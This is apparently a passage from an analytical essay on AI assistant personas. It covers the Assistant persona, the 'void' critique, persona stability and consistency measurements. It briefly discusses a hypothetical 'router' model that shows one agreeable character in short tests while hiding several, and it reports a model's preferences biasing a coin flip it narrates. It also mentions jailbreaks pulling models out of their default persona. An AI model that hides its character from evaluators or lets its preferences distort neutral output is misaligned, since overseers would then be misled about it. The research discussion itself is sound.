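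Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only this kind of updating. They are also unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI assistant does. One alternative is a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between personas to serve some goal from training, such as keeping the user engaged. A model with a router might seem to have one agreeable character in every short test even though it has several.

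Their evidence on how far the Assistant persona influences the model's output is mixed. Given a request for a cat poem without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a programming file and completed the file, much as a base model might. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences also appeared in text it wrote as the user. In one prompt, a user promised a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails, and the text stopped just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 such prompts, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model stayed near 50 percent. The result of a fair coin flip shouldn't depend on the Assistant's preferences, so this is a small but clear case of the default persona affecting text where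 it doesn't belong.

### The underspecified Assistant

Post-training can only select a character that already exists. In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) questioned whether one did, eight months before Marks and colleagues published their account. According to the essay, the pre-training text contained no character on which to base the first assistants. People made up the assistants' lines as a kind of science fiction and specified little beyond being helpful, honest and harmless. The network had to fill in the rest, partly from whatever people later wrote about chatbots. Marks and colleagues cite the essay among earlier statements of their general idea, so the two sides agree on a good deal.

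A reader of *the void* compared this to writing dialogue for an alien called a xyzzy. The writer knows about the xyzzy's planet and climate, but not its favourite video game or why it talks to humans, and so has to invent something and build on it.

Another commenter, evhub, replied that the pre-training text matters less than the essay implies, because post-training applies far more pressure. A third answered that many different characters would behave equally well in training. Both points are consistent with the formula above. If one of two personas starts out four times as likely as the other, it leads by 2 bits. A thousand examples that each favour its rival by 0.1 bits add up to 100 bits, which reverses that lead. Examples to which both personas would respond identically leave the original odds unchanged, however many there are.

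Parikh's census suggests that the unspecified traits, or at least the trivial ones, are stable from sample to sample. Claude Fable 5's answer was gouda in all eight tries, though probably nobody at Anthropic chose a cheese. The essay's objection is therefore better evidence that much of the Assistant is undesigned than that it is unstable.

Nostalgebraist does not argue against having a single persona either. In the discussion below *the void*, nostalgebraist proposes describing a much fuller character and letting helpfulness and refusals follow from it. Users could then predict refusals from knowing the character, whereas now a refusal may depend on how the model happens to interpret the role in a particular sample. The forum post *llms roleplay characters* asserts that the major laboratories other than Anthropic make essentially no effort to give the Assistant a coherent character, but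 outsiders can hardly check this claim.

One reader suggested testing this directly by training an assistant to be consistent with everything Abraham Lincoln wrote. If invented characters showed contradictions that the Lincoln model did not, poor specification would be the likely cause. The nearest existing example is a bot that nostalgebraist trained on their own blog posts, but its early versions used GPT-2 and were too weak to answer the question.

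### Leaving the Assistant and becoming someone else

Much of the disagreement comes from using "one persona" for three different conditions, which the table separates.

| Condition | When a user asks for another character | When a user changes the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stable default that gives way on request | manner, values and claims about the self change | the same character has new things to say |
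| Default that cannot be left | the old manner or values show through | the same character has new things to say |
| Stable character with poor content | the character may change | the text soon becomes repetitive again |

Both sides could accept a default persona that the model drops on request. The Assistant Axis experiments show that models can at least leave the default, and the success of the jailbreaks shows that, if anything, they leave it too easily. Qwen returned to its default after a few ordinary questions, which suggests that restoring it takes no special effort.

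This is compatible with the evidence that models struggle to play other people, because a model can be loosely tied to its default persona and still be poor at reaching any specific alternative. The axis measures only distance from the Assistant, so an angel, a demon and an unconvincing accountant could all have the same projection. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, most models varied their answers between characters but still produced clusters of caricatures. A weaker default would therefore not necessarily give survey researchers a better population.

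There is less evidence that models have a default they cannot leave at all. The coin flips and the rhyming Whitman poems show particular habits persisting where they should not. The customers who began to talk like hotel staff may be another case, although reminding them of their role mostly kept them in it.

Running out of content needs a different remedy from changing the persona. Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of change on their isolated agents, including new personas, but the new personas did not reliably make the conversations move further. Developers who weaken the default persona to stop repetition may lose its predictability without fixing the problem.

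### Steady values and varied content

A steady character and varied output are compatible in principle, as the imaginary tutor with 64 topics showed.

Lu and colleagues found a hint that real networks keep persona and content partly separate. On nearly 19,000 ordinary chat replies, the directions that distinguish personas accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects subject matter and syntax. This doesn't prove that a developer could fix the persona and leave the content free, because variation in activations is not the same as variety in the text. Claude Mythos Preview's stories for the user who only said "hi" come closer to demonstrating it, since their plots differed greatly while the themes and manner recurred.

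On contested questions, the Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in meaning, but its answers still contradicted each other. A user would instead want the model to keep the same positions across conversations but vary how it explains them.

Even harmless training can make a model's answers less consistent. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned two Qwen models on good medical advice, and in both, the repeatability of the moral ratings they gave while role-playing characters fell by 26 percent. Training on harmful advice about medicine, finance or sport reduced it by 38 to 47 percent. These figures are for assigned characters, not the Assistant, but the same measure would work for the default persona. An experimenter could ask the model the same moral questions in many conversations, have it write a story in each, and check whether the ratings stay the same while the stories change.

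Fiction makes it harder to say whose values should be steady. Kind (2025) points out in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people also speak as several characters, for example in improvised theatre or when they switch between ways of talking. An actor can play a smuggler convincingly without becoming one. Similarly, a model could play a smuggler who threatens, lies and boasts within the story, while still declining to give the user a working plan for getting goods past customs. A test would have to score the performance and the refusal separately, because a judge who looked only for harmless text would mark down the good performance, and one who looked only for a convincing smuggler would reward the working plan.
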